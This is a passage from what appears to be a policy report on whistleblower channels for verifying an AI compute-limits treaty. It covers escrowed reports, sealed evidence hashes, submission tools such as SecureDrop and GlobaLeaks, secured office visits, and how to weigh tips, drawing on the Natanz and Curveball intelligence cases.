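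The drawback of an escrow is that many reports are never released. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where a tenth of victims would complain directly, and chose the other figures after informally asking professors and students. An escrow that needed two reports raised a harasser's chance of being investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%. But nearly 75% of the escrowed reports were never matched, and 97.1% were never matched when the escrow needed three. When they assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, the escrow slightly reduced investigations, because it diverted people who would otherwise have done so. They conclude that escrows help most when few people report and several people know about the wrongdoing. A covert training run meets both conditions. They would also let anyone who has deposited a report take it to the authorities alone at any time, and an AI channel should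 do the same.

If 30 witnesses each report with probability 5%, as assumed earlier, a direct channel gets at least one report 79% of the time, and an escrow with a threshold of two opens 45% of the time. To match the direct channel, the escrow would have to raise each person's probability of reporting from 5% to about 9.4%, and nobody knows whether it would. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate et al., 2018) cites encouraging figures from Callisto, a nonprofit that ran such a system at 13 universities. Survivors of sexual assault who visited its website were five times as likely to report as those who did not, but people who look for a reporting website are probably already more inclined to report.

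Waiting also gives the Prover time. Suppose two of the witnesses to a 90-day run on 20,000 chips report on random days during the run. On average, the first report arrives on day 30 and the second on day 60. In the month between them, the chips perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the limit in the MIRI draft. Forwarding a report of a hidden building at once would make sense, since a visit can settle it fairly easily. Disputes about what a declared cluster computed are harder to settle and might justify waiting for a second witness. In either case the insider should decide whether to wait, because the insider takes the risk.

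### Matching reports that nobody can read

An ordinary escrow agent can read every report it holds, so a Prover could bribe or hack the agent to find out who has accused it. Callisto designed a system that avoids this, which Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe. Adapted to AI sites, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The engineer's computer sends a disguised version of the site's identifier to a server, which helps turn it into a random-looking code without learning which site it is. The same site always gets the same code.
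2. From this code, the engineer's computer derives a straight line on a graph. The height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is a secret key, which the computer uses to lock the report.
3. The engineer deposits the locked report with one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so the point doesn't reveal the key.
4. A second engineer who reports the same site gets the same line but deposits a different point. Two points determine a line, so a lawyer who receives both can calculate the key and open both reports.

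For example, the line through (2, 13) and (5, 22) rises by 3 for each step to the right and crosses the vertical axis at 7, so the key is 7. Callisto uses numbers about 77 digits long. A separate marker derived from the same code lets the database detect that two reports match, even though it can't read either.

Both people have to identify the site in the same way, or the system won't match their reports. One engineer might give an address and another a code name. Callisto requires fairly unambiguous identifiers, such as an email address or phone number, and lets a person enter several, any of which can produce a match. An AI channel could use both a map square and a facility number.

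Someone who stole the server's secret could also try every plausible identifier to find out whom people had accused. This danger is greater here than at a university, because a state has a limited number of data centres and already knows where its own secret ones are. Callisto splits the secret between two servers under different administrators. It also assumes that nobody has compromised the user's computer, a poor assumption for an engineer using a work laptop.

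Arun and colleagues go further by dividing the whole escrow among several organisations. Until the threshold is reached, nobody can read a report or identify its author without compromising at least half of them. This suits a treaty well, because if the United States, China and three neutral states each ran one of five offices, neither power could open or trace a report without help from at least two other offices. Every employee would register in advance, so that registering wouldn't look suspicious, and the offices would regularly file dummy reports to hide when real ones arrived.

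Each person also chooses their own threshold. If three people report the same thing with thresholds of two, three and five, the system releases nothing, because the person who chose three needs two other reports to be released with theirs, and the person who chose five needs four. If a fourth person then reports with a threshold of three, the system releases three of the reports and keeps holding the one with a threshold of five. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer or a government might want a threshold of 50 or more. If only 30 people know about a covert run, that threshold could never be met. Rajan and colleagues fixed Callisto's threshold at two, partly because they thought it unreasonable to ask a distressed person to choose a number with no basis for choosing. An AI channel could offer a choice between one and two and explain what each means.

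Rajan and colleagues also doubt that people would trust a group of organisations, because a group is harder to hold accountable when something goes wrong. This objection is weaker for a treaty, because its members would not trust a single organisation either.

A Prover can also test an escrow by ordering a loyal employee to report its own hidden cluster and seeing whether a match follows. Arun and colleagues consider every allegation escrow vulnerable to this. Their main defence is to give the authority that receives matching reports the real identities of everyone who filed them, so that people who file fake reports risk prosecution. *Cryptography for #MeToo* likewise proposes a protocol that makes false accusations traceable. A government that ordered the test would not fear its own prosecutors, but it would have to consider that its fake report would count as the second one and release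 the real report to the Verifier. The test would reveal that somebody had talked, but it would also start the inquiry.

### Sealing a file

Sometimes a form is not enough, but the insider has evidence that would settle the matter, such as the log of the covert run. The insider can calculate the log's hash, send it with the form, and leave the log sealed with a cleared intermediary. A common type of hash is 256 bits long, or 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown log from its hash or to make a different file with the same hash.

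If an inspector later opens the log and calculates the same hash, the log has not changed since the insider sealed it. A receipt for the hash dated before the dispute also shows that the insider didn't write the log after the dispute began. But an engineer with a grudge can invent a log and produce a valid hash of it. The hash doesn't show who wrote the log, whether pages are missing, or whether the training run took place.

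A hash of a short document can also give away its contents. There are only about 18 billion ways to fill in the form above, so a single graphics card can hash them all in under a minute and look for the match. Adding a long random number to the document before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret until somebody needs to check the document against the hash.

The insider should not let the Prover see the hash of a company file too early. A cautious company may give each employee a slightly different copy of a sensitive document, with an extra space or a changed digit. It could then hash every copy and find out whose the insider had sealed. The intermediary should keep the hash confidential. Alternatively, the insider could seal a file that many people share.

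Sealing each piece of evidence separately also helps. If the log, the configuration files and a photograph of the building each have their own hash, the intermediary can answer a denial that the building exists by opening the photograph without opening the configuration files.

The Prover can use the same technique on its own declarations. Harack and colleagues call this cryptographic escrow. A state commits to information, such as the location of its sensitive facilities, without revealing it, and later reveals parts of it in response to specific challenges. For example, a state that will declare its military clusters only in this form could give the Verifier a separate hash for each one, made with its own random number. If a tip then names a building, the Verifier can challenge the state to open the entry for it. The state can open that entry and keep the others secret, but it can't add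 an entry for a building it left out, because the Verifier already has the complete list of hashes.

The challenge reveals to the Prover which building somebody reported. The Verifier could hide the real challenge among others about different addresses, but the Prover would have to reveal another secret each time one of those addresses turned out to be a declared site. The best compromise is probably for the Verifier to issue a few routine challenges every month, whether or not there has been a tip.

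### What a zero-knowledge proof could add

A hash shows that a sealed file is unchanged but does not reveal its contents. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In principle, an insider could use one to prove that the log with a certain hash records more than 10²⁴ operations, and the Verifier would not learn the exact total or any of the training run's settings.

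The proof would still cover only the contents of the file, so an invented log would pass as easily as a real one. The log would need a digital signature that the insider can't forge, such as one from a monitoring device that both sides have inspected. The insider could then prove that a trusted device signed the log and that the total is above the limit. However, if such a device were already monitoring the cluster, the Verifier could get the log from it without an insider's help. An insider's proof about a signed log would be most useful when the Prover has secretly moved a monitored chip or withheld the device's records from the Verifier.

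Similar techniques could also show that the person reporting works for the Prover. An employee could prove that they are one of 500 people on a list without revealing which one. Arun and colleagues' escrow already does something close to this by other cryptographic means, since its offices can check that a person has registered without learning who they are. Such a check would keep out strangers and most automated spam, which a plain form cannot do, but it wouldn't stop a registered employee from lying.

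Creating a zero-knowledge proof about a calculation usually takes much more computing than the calculation itself, so proving things about a whole training run is far harder than proving that a number in a short log exceeds a limit. Harack and colleagues list these proofs as a subject for further research and think that major advances could completely change what states can verify, but a reporting channel that had to open next year should not depend on such advances.

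### A full account

The full account is sometimes unavoidable. If the Prover has disguised a forbidden training run as permitted work, the evidence may be in how the code behaves, and an engineer then can't explain the deception without describing the code. A full account is also the most convincing kind of report, because investigators can ask follow-up questions, compare details with other sources, and notice when someone is describing a system they have never used. But the details that are hardest to fake are often also the ones a rival would most want.

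An engineer should therefore give a full account only to a cleared intermediary, and preferably only after a smaller disclosure has failed to settle the matter. The engineer could first submit a form naming the cluster and the months, with hashes of the evidence attached but none of the evidence revealed. If the Prover admits the violation or an inspector confirms it, the engineer never has to explain how the model works. If the Prover offers an innocent explanation, the intermediary can open the one item that would contradict it. The engineer would describe the training method last, and only if a specific disagreement depends on it.

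## Building a submission system for a monitored workplace

The engineer who knows about the covert run has to get a report out of a monitored workplace, even if the report is only 34 bits long. The engineer may be using a company laptop on a company network, in rooms with cameras. If the Prover is a state, it may also control the telephone lines. A submission system has to protect the engineer's identity and the content of the report, and hide the fact that the engineer contacted anyone.

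An employer that knows which engineer wrote to the Verifier can decide whom to question without reading the message. Smaller signs can matter too. A former insider cited in AIWI's *AI Companies* said managers would automatically learn that an employee had attended training on how to report wrongdoing. AIWI also found that some AI employees suspect their company's reporting channel is a trap.

### SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks

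SecureDrop is open-source software that news organisations use to receive documents from anonymous sources. More than 60 media organisations use it, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop* page, which describes the US nonprofit's own project. A submission works as follows:

1. The source connects through Tor, a network that passes traffic through a chain of relays so that the server never learns the source's internet address.
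2. The server creates two random codenames. The source logs in with one, and the journalists see the other. Sources can't choose their own, because a chosen name might give them away.
3. The source uploads a message or files, and the server encrypts them so that only the newsroom's key can open them.
4. A journalist downloads the encrypted files and opens them in isolation, in case they contain malicious software. In SecureDrop's older set-up, the journalist carries them by hand to a computer that never connects to the internet. The newer one uses a specially configured laptop with separate environments for decrypting and viewing.
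5. The journalist leaves a reply, which the source can read by logging in again.

SecureDrop's server records only the time of each source's latest submission and overwrites the previous one, so it keeps no history of the conversation. The newsroom owns the server and keeps it on its own premises. SecureDrop's developers wanted to cut out telephone and email companies because US investigators had learned to get their records secretly. In one leak case, investigators subpoenaed records for twenty Associated Press phone lines without the AP's knowledge. A treaty body could keep its server in its own building, preferably one that the host country's courts can't order it to open.

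The host still has to be trustworthy, because the server encrypts the reports. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* for version 0.3 explains that someone who controls the server can read submissions and codenames as they arrive, and that unencrypted text may stay in the server's memory for up to 24 hours. A treaty channel would do better to encrypt the report on the sender's computer, as Callisto does.

GlobaLeaks is similar software for a wider range of users, including companies' compliance departments and human rights groups. It also works with an ordinary browser, which is easier to use but may let third parties record the whistleblower's internet address. The operator can require Tor instead.

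GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol* gives each whistleblower a random 16-digit receipt for logging in again. The receipt also unlocks the whistleblower's encryption key, so a thief who copied the database might try to guess the receipt. The developers made each guess take about a second of computation, so a million machines would need about 317 years to try every receipt. Each report has its own key, and the system locks a separate copy of that key for each authorised recipient, so a recipient's stolen password opens only the reports that recipient was allowed to see.

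Key escrow, an optional feature, lets administrators restore access when recipients lose their passwords, but it could also let them read the reports. GlobaLeaks recommends it to operators who worry about losing data and advises against it where only recipients should have access. In a treaty channel, the state that supplied the administrator could read everything, so the feature should stay off unless the treaty body can divide the escrow key between both sides.

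### Official channels for AI workers

The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, opened its own reporting channel in late November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* takes anonymous reports in any EU language from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises. They can attach documents and use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those eligible. An electrician under contract to a provider would therefore seem to qualify, but would not under California's SB 53.

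Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that legal protection would apply only from August 2026, about eight months after the tool launched. Until then, anyone whose employer found them out had no protection under the act. The AI Office also runs a complaints channel for companies that build on other developers' models, but the European Commission requires those complainants to identify themselves.

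The EU's whistleblower tool accepts information "in any relevant format", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). That suits a regulator that may need the full evidence and has a legal duty to keep it confidential. But a treaty channel that accepted any format would encourage engineers to send configuration files and code.

In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through the office's secure whistleblower portal, which also accepts anonymous complaints (local news report, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Like the EU tool, the portal sends reports to a regulator rather than a treaty Verifier.

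### What an online tool cannot hide

SecureDrop's developers assume that the source's computer is free of malicious software, but that assumption can't be relied on for a laptop that the employer administers. They also warn that a local network can see when someone uses Tor, and can block it. An adversary that watches the whole internet may be able to link a source to a particular SecureDrop server, or compare the people who have read about SecureDrop with the people who have used Tor.

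GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* says that the software can't help someone with a surveillance device in their home. An observer who can't decrypt the traffic can still tell whistleblowers, recipients and administrators apart, because each produces a different traffic pattern. If three of a company's thousand engineers used such a tool last month, the employer would have only three people to question, even though encryption kept their messages secret.

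Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Tor, virtual private networks and the encryption built into ordinary websites. These tools are not designed for users who are on camera or whose computers have a backdoor. Besides identifying a message's author, the Prover might block or alter the message.

Making everybody use the channel would help a little. The agreement could require each employee to send a message of the same size every month, and nearly all of these messages would mean "nothing to report". Someone watching the network would learn nothing from the traffic, but a camera behind the desk would still record the screen.

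Baker and colleagues still see a use for online tools when the people who know about a violation are not closely watched. That probably describes a supplier's accountant, but not a researcher on a secret government project. A treaty could offer the accountant an online form and rely on in-person meetings with the researcher.

### Routine visits to a secured office

Baker and colleagues propose an alternative in which the Verifier physically secures an office near the Prover's premises, and the agreement requires the Prover to send relevant employees there at regular intervals. Because all of these employees make scheduled visits, going to the office does not reveal who is reporting a violation.

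Every visit has to last the same length of time. If most people leave after ten minutes and one stays for forty, the Prover's guard outside can identify the whistleblower by timing the visits. Employees with nothing to report therefore need something to do, and they could usefully spend the time checking their employer's declarations on the supervised computer.

Equal visits make follow-up slow, because calling one engineer back for a second conversation exposes that engineer. The intermediary could hold its question until the next scheduled visit, but on a quarterly schedule the covert run might finish before then. It would be better for the office to recall a randomly chosen group every week and include the engineer in one of those groups.

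A Prover could defeat the scheme by sending the wrong people. Baker and colleagues suggest several checks:

- The Verifier looks up visitors' publications and social media to confirm what they work on.
- It tests whether visitors know what someone in their job should know.
- It compares the number of people the Prover claims to employ in a role with the number that such work usually takes.

If the Prover sends impostors or leaves some colleagues behind, the visitors can report it. The headcount check can draw on some public data. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Companies define "contributor" differently, though, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink these teams, so a small team may soon be no evidence that anyone is missing.

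The Prover will worry about what employees carry into the office, and the Verifier will worry that the Prover has made an employee carry a recorder. A jointly run search at the door for phones and storage devices would address both concerns. The search can't stop managers from questioning employees afterwards, so the agreement should forbid such questioning and give employees a way to report it on their next visit.

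### A neutral building and a delayed release

An office near the Prover's premises leaves the whistleblower within the Prover's reach. The neutral building in Harack and colleagues' one-bit scheme would be safer. The scheme's designers could also offer whistleblowers and their families permanent sanctuary in a non-aligned country, or wait to release the pooled answers until a large group has visited over many days.

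Sanctuary suits people who accept that the Prover will identify them, because not returning home reveals that they made the report. It is of little use if their family is still in the Prover's country, so relatives would have to travel too. Some governments would refuse to let whole families of AI researchers leave together. Delayed release suits people who intend to go back to their jobs after reporting.

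The longer the Verifier waits to act on a report, the more people the Prover has to suspect. Suppose a developer sends each of 1,254 employees, the number credited on Gemini, once a quarter. About 19 visit each working day and 96 each week, so the Prover has 19 suspects if the Verifier acts the same day, 96 if reports are released weekly, and all 1,254 if they are released quarterly. But the run on 20,000 chips continues during the delay. It performs about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations in a week, nearly five times the limit in the MIRI draft, and finishes within a quarter.

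Weekly release seems a fair compromise for commercial developers, with two adjustments. People from the same site should visit in the same week, because if a report names a site where only four of that week's visitors worked, the Prover has four suspects rather than 96. The Verifier should also vary the time between receiving a report and acting on it, or the date of an inspection will indicate which week the report came from.

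The table compares what the different systems protect.

| System | Identity | Content | Fact of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | Tor and random codenames hide it, unless someone has compromised the source's computer | Encryption protects it, except from someone who controls the server as it arrives | Weak: the local network can see that someone is using Tor |
| GlobaLeaks | Tor hides it; an ordinary browser may expose the internet address | Each report has its own key, but key escrow may let administrators in | Weak: traffic patterns show who is a whistleblower |
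| EU AI Office tool | The whistleblower may stay anonymous | The AI Office can read everything, under confidentiality rules | Weak if the employer controls the device |
| Routine visits | The Verifier's staff may know who reported; the Prover should not | The Prover can't see or alter it | Strong: everybody visits |
| Neutral facility with delayed release | Both sides see only pooled results | The designers decide in advance what the system releases | Strong: neither the visit nor its date singles anyone out |

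### Cost and coverage

SecureDrop is free, and the hardware costs roughly $2,200 to $2,400. The operator also needs an administrator and trained readers, who will cost far more than the hardware. Visits are expensive mainly because they take up employees' time. Baker and colleagues point out that sending every employee would be especially impractical at the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud company AWS, which have around 100,000 employees each.

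For a rough estimate, suppose each person visits four times a year, spends 15 minutes in a private room and loses an hour of work, which costs the employer $100. A room is open for 2,000 hours a year.

| | All 100,000 employees | 1,254 people on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 400,000 | 5,016 |
| Working time lost | About 220 full-time jobs | About 3 full-time jobs |
| Private rooms needed | 50 | 1 |
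| Cost of lost time | $40 million | $0.5 million |

A company that spends billions on frontier models could afford even the larger sum. Security is probably the harder objection, since a foreign Verifier would have 400,000 private meetings a year with the company's staff and could use any of them to try to recruit a spy. Restricting the visits to relevant employees reduces both this risk and the cost, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it may also reduce coverage.

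How much coverage is lost by inviting only the 1,254 employees depends on whom the Prover uses for the violation. Under the earlier assumption, 30 people know about a covert run and each reports with probability 5% when given the chance. If all 100,000 employees visit, the chance of at least one report is 79%. If only the 1,254 visit, and they include 20 of the 30 witnesses, the chance is 64%, with about one eightieth as many visits. Inviting a random tenth of the company would require eight times as many visits as inviting the 1,254 and give only a 14% chance of a report.

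If the list is fixed, a Prover that knows who is on it can give the secret work to people who aren't, and the 64% falls to zero. Adding a random tenth of everyone else would raise it to about 14% per round. For a hidden cluster that stays in use all year, the chance over four rounds is about 45% if witnesses decide afresh each time. The Verifier should therefore invite the people closest to frontier training every time and add a random sample of the rest, drawing the names itself.

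### Limiting leaks through the system itself

A treaty channel mostly has to keep documents out, unlike SecureDrop, which was built to help newsrooms receive them. The first submission can therefore be the fixed form alone, with no way to attach a file. This also stops strangers from sending malicious software or swamping the office with huge uploads, two problems that SecureDrop's developers list.

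Later messages may need some free text, because an intermediary will want to ask what the engineer saw. A limit of 2,000 characters per message would leave room for an answer but not for model weights. A short training secret would still fit, so the cleared intermediary has to read each message before passing anything on.

If the intermediary needs evidence, it can request one item at a time through the same kind of inbox that the EU tool provides. The system would open a slot for a single file of a stated type and size, such as one photograph of up to five megabytes, and close it after the upload, so an engineer could not send a whole folder. The intermediary should have to record why it needs each item, so that the Prover can later check whether the intermediary was collecting trade secrets.

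Separate keys limit the damage if one is stolen. In SecureDrop, one submission key opens every document in the newsroom's store. GlobaLeaks is safer because it uses a separate key for each report. A treaty channel could go further by using different keys for the form, the evidence and any record of the engineer's name. The officer on duty would hold only the key to the forms, and opening evidence would require two officers from different countries. A spy who recruited the duty officer would then get the sites and dates from the forms but not the training logs submitted as evidence.

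Deletion rules are harder to set. GlobaLeaks deletes reports after 90 days by default, on the ground that the risk of exposure grows as reports accumulate. But the example run itself lasts 90 days, and a dispute about it could last years. The office could keep the short finding and the sealed evidence until the dispute is over, and delete login records and names early unless they are needed to protect the whistleblower. The engineer should know the deletion dates in advance, since they can't continue the conversation once the receipt expires.

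### Marks that identify the source

A document can identify the person who leaked it even if the channel works perfectly. In the best-known example, Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, mailed a printed copy of a classified report to the news site *The Intercept* in May 2017. The report described Russian attempts to hack American election systems. The journalists showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine. Creases in the pages suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it, and of those six, only Winner's work computer had a record of emails with the news site. The FBI arrested her within days, and in 2018 a judge sentenced her to 63 months in prison.

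After *The Intercept* published the document, outside experts noticed a pattern of tiny yellow dots on the pages. Many colour printers add such dots to encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The dots became the famous part of the story, but by the FBI's account, the list of people who had printed the report and the trace of earlier contact were enough to find her without them.

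Submission software does little to stop a file from identifying the person who submitted it. GlobaLeaks can't protect someone who submits a file that only they owned or had recently viewed. By default, it also leaves hidden data, such as an author's name, in uploaded files because that data may be part of the evidence. Under its guidance, recipients who share a file with outsiders should give them a printed copy. Printing removes the hidden data but leaves any mark that is visible on the page or built into the wording.

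The safest rule for a treaty channel is that the intermediary never shows the Prover a document it received from an insider, even to ask whether it is authentic. Instead, the intermediary should restate the relevant facts in its own words and let an inspector check them on site. If only the document can settle a dispute, the insider should have the chance to refuse, or to reach safety before it is shown.

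## Judging whether a tip is strong enough to act on

A form that names a building, two months and a range of chips tells a Verifier where to look. But checking takes money and irritates the Prover, so somebody has to decide which tips are worth pursuing. There are four steps:

1. Check that the tip concerns the agreement, mainly by comparing it with the Declaration.
2. Check whether the source was in a position to know.
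3. Look for signs of the violation that don't come from the source.
4. Choose the next measure, which could be anything from a polite question to a demand to switch off the chips.

The intermediary should take the first two steps, because it can question the insider without exposing them. The intermediary and the Verifier can both help with the third, and the Verifier needs to take the last.

### The size of the sorting job

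The SEC, which pays for useful tips, received about 24,980 in fiscal 2024, roughly double the number two years earlier, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). But two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The same two sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Everyone else sent about 11,000 tips in fiscal 2024 and 15,000 in fiscal 2025.

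The SEC gave awards to 47 people in fiscal 2024, 48 in 2025 and 65 in 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Dividing awards by tips (47 by 24,980, or about one in 500) does not show what share of tips are good. The SEC pays only when a tip leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, and only after it has collected money, so most people who receive awards reported years earlier. Several people can share one case (the 48 people in fiscal 2025 came from 31 cases). Some useful tips earn nothing. One whistleblower helped SEC staff understand complex transactions and find witnesses, but received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing by the time of its final order. The two prolific senders also inflate the number of tips, which lowers the percentage regardless of the quality of the rest.

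To measure properly how often tips succeed, an AI treaty body would have to follow each year's tips for several years and count how many led to an inquiry and how many of those inquiries found a violation. It should also count everything one person sends about one site as a single tip.

Sorting tips takes fairly little staff time, even at the SEC's scale. If a first look takes half an hour, 25,000 tips take 12,500 hours, or about seven full-time jobs. Investigations take far more. Orrick (2026), another law firm, reports that the SEC closed 1,095 investigations in fiscal 2025 without taking enforcement action. A treaty body would need a budget for inquiries that find nothing. Otherwise, its staff would be tempted to ignore any tip that doesn't come with proof.

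Ignoring tips also discourages later ones. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) report that whistleblowers commonly had to overcome doubt that anyone would act. They recommend enough staff and funding to handle tips well.

### Whether the source could know

At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The sample contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, so it can't show that insiders are right more often than outsiders. It does suggest that a good source is an insider who broadly understands the wrongdoing. To check whether an engineer is an insider, an intermediary can ask which entrance the staff use or when the generators arrived, preferably including a question it can already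 answer. The engineer can answer such questions without explaining how the model works.

Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. An engineer who helped hide the cluster may play down their role, but probably knows better than anyone else where the chips are.

A source's access matters less when the Verifier can repeat the source's reasoning. Harry Markopolos, one of the few outsiders in the sample, worked out from financial data that Bernard Madoff's investment fund had to be a fraud. He warned the SEC for years without success. If an outsider deduces from electricity prices and shipping records that a hidden cluster exists, the Verifier can check the deduction.

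### From two reports to a probability

In the earlier illustration of the one-bit scheme, the chance of at least two reports was 45% if there was a covert run and 9% if the developer was complying. Suppose that 2% of developers are secretly breaking the agreement. Among 1,000 developers, about 9 of the 20 violators would produce at least two reports, and so would about 88 of the 980 that are complying. Only 9 of these 97 developers, or about 9%, have broken the rules, so on these figures a developer is probably complying even when two engineers name the same building.

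Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easy to extend. The odds of a violation after new evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if there is a violation:

(0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (0.45 ÷ 0.09) ≈ 0.102, which is a probability of about 9%

Satellite pictures of the named address might then show a new electrical substation and a large cooling plant. If the Verifier would find this in 60% of real cases and 6% of false ones, the evidence is ten times as likely if there was a violation, and the probability of a violation rises to about 50%. Sales records might also show a large delivery of AI chips that match no declared cluster. If that is five times as likely in a real case as in a false one, the probability reaches about 84%.

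The starting figure of 2% is invented, and a new treaty body would have no track record to estimate it from. The table shows how much the result depends on this figure.

| Evidence so far | Starting at 0.5% | Starting at 2% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports | 2% | 9% | 36% |
| Plus the satellite pictures | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Plus the sales records | 56% | 84% | 97% |

People who disagree about how much to trust a Prover will therefore judge the same two reports differently, but they will disagree less once they have the physical evidence.

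The multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, given whether a violation occurred. Suppose the second engineer had only heard the story from the first. The two reports then count as one, which is only about twice as likely if there was a violation as if there wasn't, and the probability after both is 4%. Suppose also that the sales records turn out to be an invoice for the same cooling plant that the satellite photographed. They add no new evidence, and the final probability is about 29% instead of 84%, even though the file looks just as thick.

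The Verifier must also take missing evidence into account. If it looks for the substation and finds nothing, the probability should fall from 9% to about 4%. The Prover may have hidden the substation, and the better it is at hiding things, the less a photograph without one counts in its favour. But such a photograph can hardly count against the Prover.

### Signs that leave the technology alone

A covert training run leaves physical and financial traces, most of which reveal nothing about the model. With their servers and cooling, 20,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 draw roughly 30 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American homes. Based on figures that Baker and colleagues cite, a site cooled by evaporation would use 1.3 to 2.1 million litres of water a day, although some data centres use chillers and need almost none. At about $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $600 million.

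| Evidence | What it might show | Innocent explanation | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | About 30 megawatts, day and night | An ordinary data centre, a cryptocurrency mine, a factory | Little from monthly totals; minute-by-minute readings could hint at utilisation |
| Satellite images | A substation, cooling equipment, waste heat | The same | Little that its own satellites don't show |
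| Chip sales records | 20,000 chips that match no declared cluster | Resale, storage, a clerical error | Which chips the Prover can buy |
| Construction records | Backup generators, floors built for heavy racks | An ordinary data centre | The layout, which matters at a military base |
| Finance records | Large payments to a chip supplier through a little-known company | Another purchase | Prices and business partners |

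A few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre's power use, but Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover could run hidden cables or unmetered generators. They suggest comparing the meter readings with the cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off. Large AI data centres often have their own substations, which makes them easier to notice unless the Prover spreads the chips over several sites. Partly for such reasons, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the main layers of verification.

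Power, water, heat and a substation all show only that somebody is running a large data centre, so a Verifier should count them as roughly one piece of evidence. Sales records are more valuable because they can distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers. Asking the local power company for its bills may warn the Prover, but the Verifier may be able to get sales records from a supplier abroad, and it can order satellite pictures without asking anyone.

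If the covert run took place in a declared data centre, buildings and invoices prove little, because everyone knows the chips are there. Electricity bills can still show that the Declaration falsely lists a cluster as idle, since an idle cluster would not draw 30 megawatts throughout the spring. They are almost useless when the Prover admits that the chips were busy but misstates what they computed.

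### Natanz and Curveball

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work at a press conference in Washington, where it named a secret site near Natanz. The group wanted to bring down the Iranian government, so it was not a neutral source. It also described the site imprecisely, as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. In December, a Washington research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, published commercial satellite pictures of the site and concluded that Iran was building a plant to enrich uranium with centrifuges. The head of the IAEA visited in February 2003 and saw a small pilot plant and underground halls meant for tens of thousands of centrifuges.

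The address was enough to act on because anyone with a satellite picture could check it and inspectors could go there. Nobody had to trust the group or learn how the centrifuges worked. Being right once didn't make the group reliable. In 2015 it announced another secret enrichment site, and outside analysts found that its photograph of a heavy door came from a safe manufacturer's website.

Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare Natanz, because its agreement with the IAEA required design details only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA based its finding that Iran had breached its obligations on nuclear material and activities that Iran had failed to report. An AI treaty could leave a similar gap if it let states add new clusters to a register every 90 days, because a Prover could finish the example run before it had to list the building. The treaty should require the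 Declaration before the chips arrive.

The informant known as Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. He described mobile factories for biological weapons and said he had been present when an accident killed 12 workers in 1998. American analysts relied on him more than on anyone else when they concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had such factories. The claim turned out to be false, but Secretary of State Colin Powell had already repeated it to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

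Each of the checks described above failed in this case. The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball, and the Defense Intelligence Agency saw its job as passing on his reports, leaving analysts to judge whether he was telling the truth. The analysts mainly judged whether his story was technically plausible. American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work, but a competent engineer can invent a workable factory. Travel records and interviews eventually showed that he had been fired in 1995 and was out of the country at the time of the supposed accident. These dates disproved his story, which the technical detail had only made more convincing. An AI channel that collects dates and places before it collects training methods would therefore lose less reliability than one might fear.

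The corroboration was also weak. Analysts believed three other people supported the story. One had already been judged a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and it was back in use by July. Another later took back his statement. Some of the details investigators confirmed in Curveball's account showed only that the places he named existed, or that he had been to them. The October assessment still attributed the claim about the factories to multiple sources.

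Analysts explained away evidence that the mobile factories didn't exist. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the route the factories supposedly took at one site, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. They treated years of fruitless UN searches as a sign that the factories were well hidden. UN inspectors reached the site a few days after Powell's speech and found the wall and no trace of biological weapons, but this changed few minds in Washington.

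An AI Verifier could adopt a few rules to avoid giving a weak tip too much weight. One named office should be responsible for testing each source. Every finding should record how many people it depends on and how each of them knows, so that three reports based on one rumour aren't counted as three witnesses. When somebody withdraws a tip, the Verifier should correct every assessment that used it. Staff should write down what they expect to see at a site before they look, which makes it harder to explain away an empty building.

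### Tips planted by a rival

Curveball apparently lied to get asylum, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had directed him. But a rival state could plant a false tip, whether to get inspectors into a missile base or to interrupt a competitor's training run. It could also send so many tips that staff stopped reading them, or plant one spectacular falsehood and then expose it so that nobody would believe the next real whistleblower.

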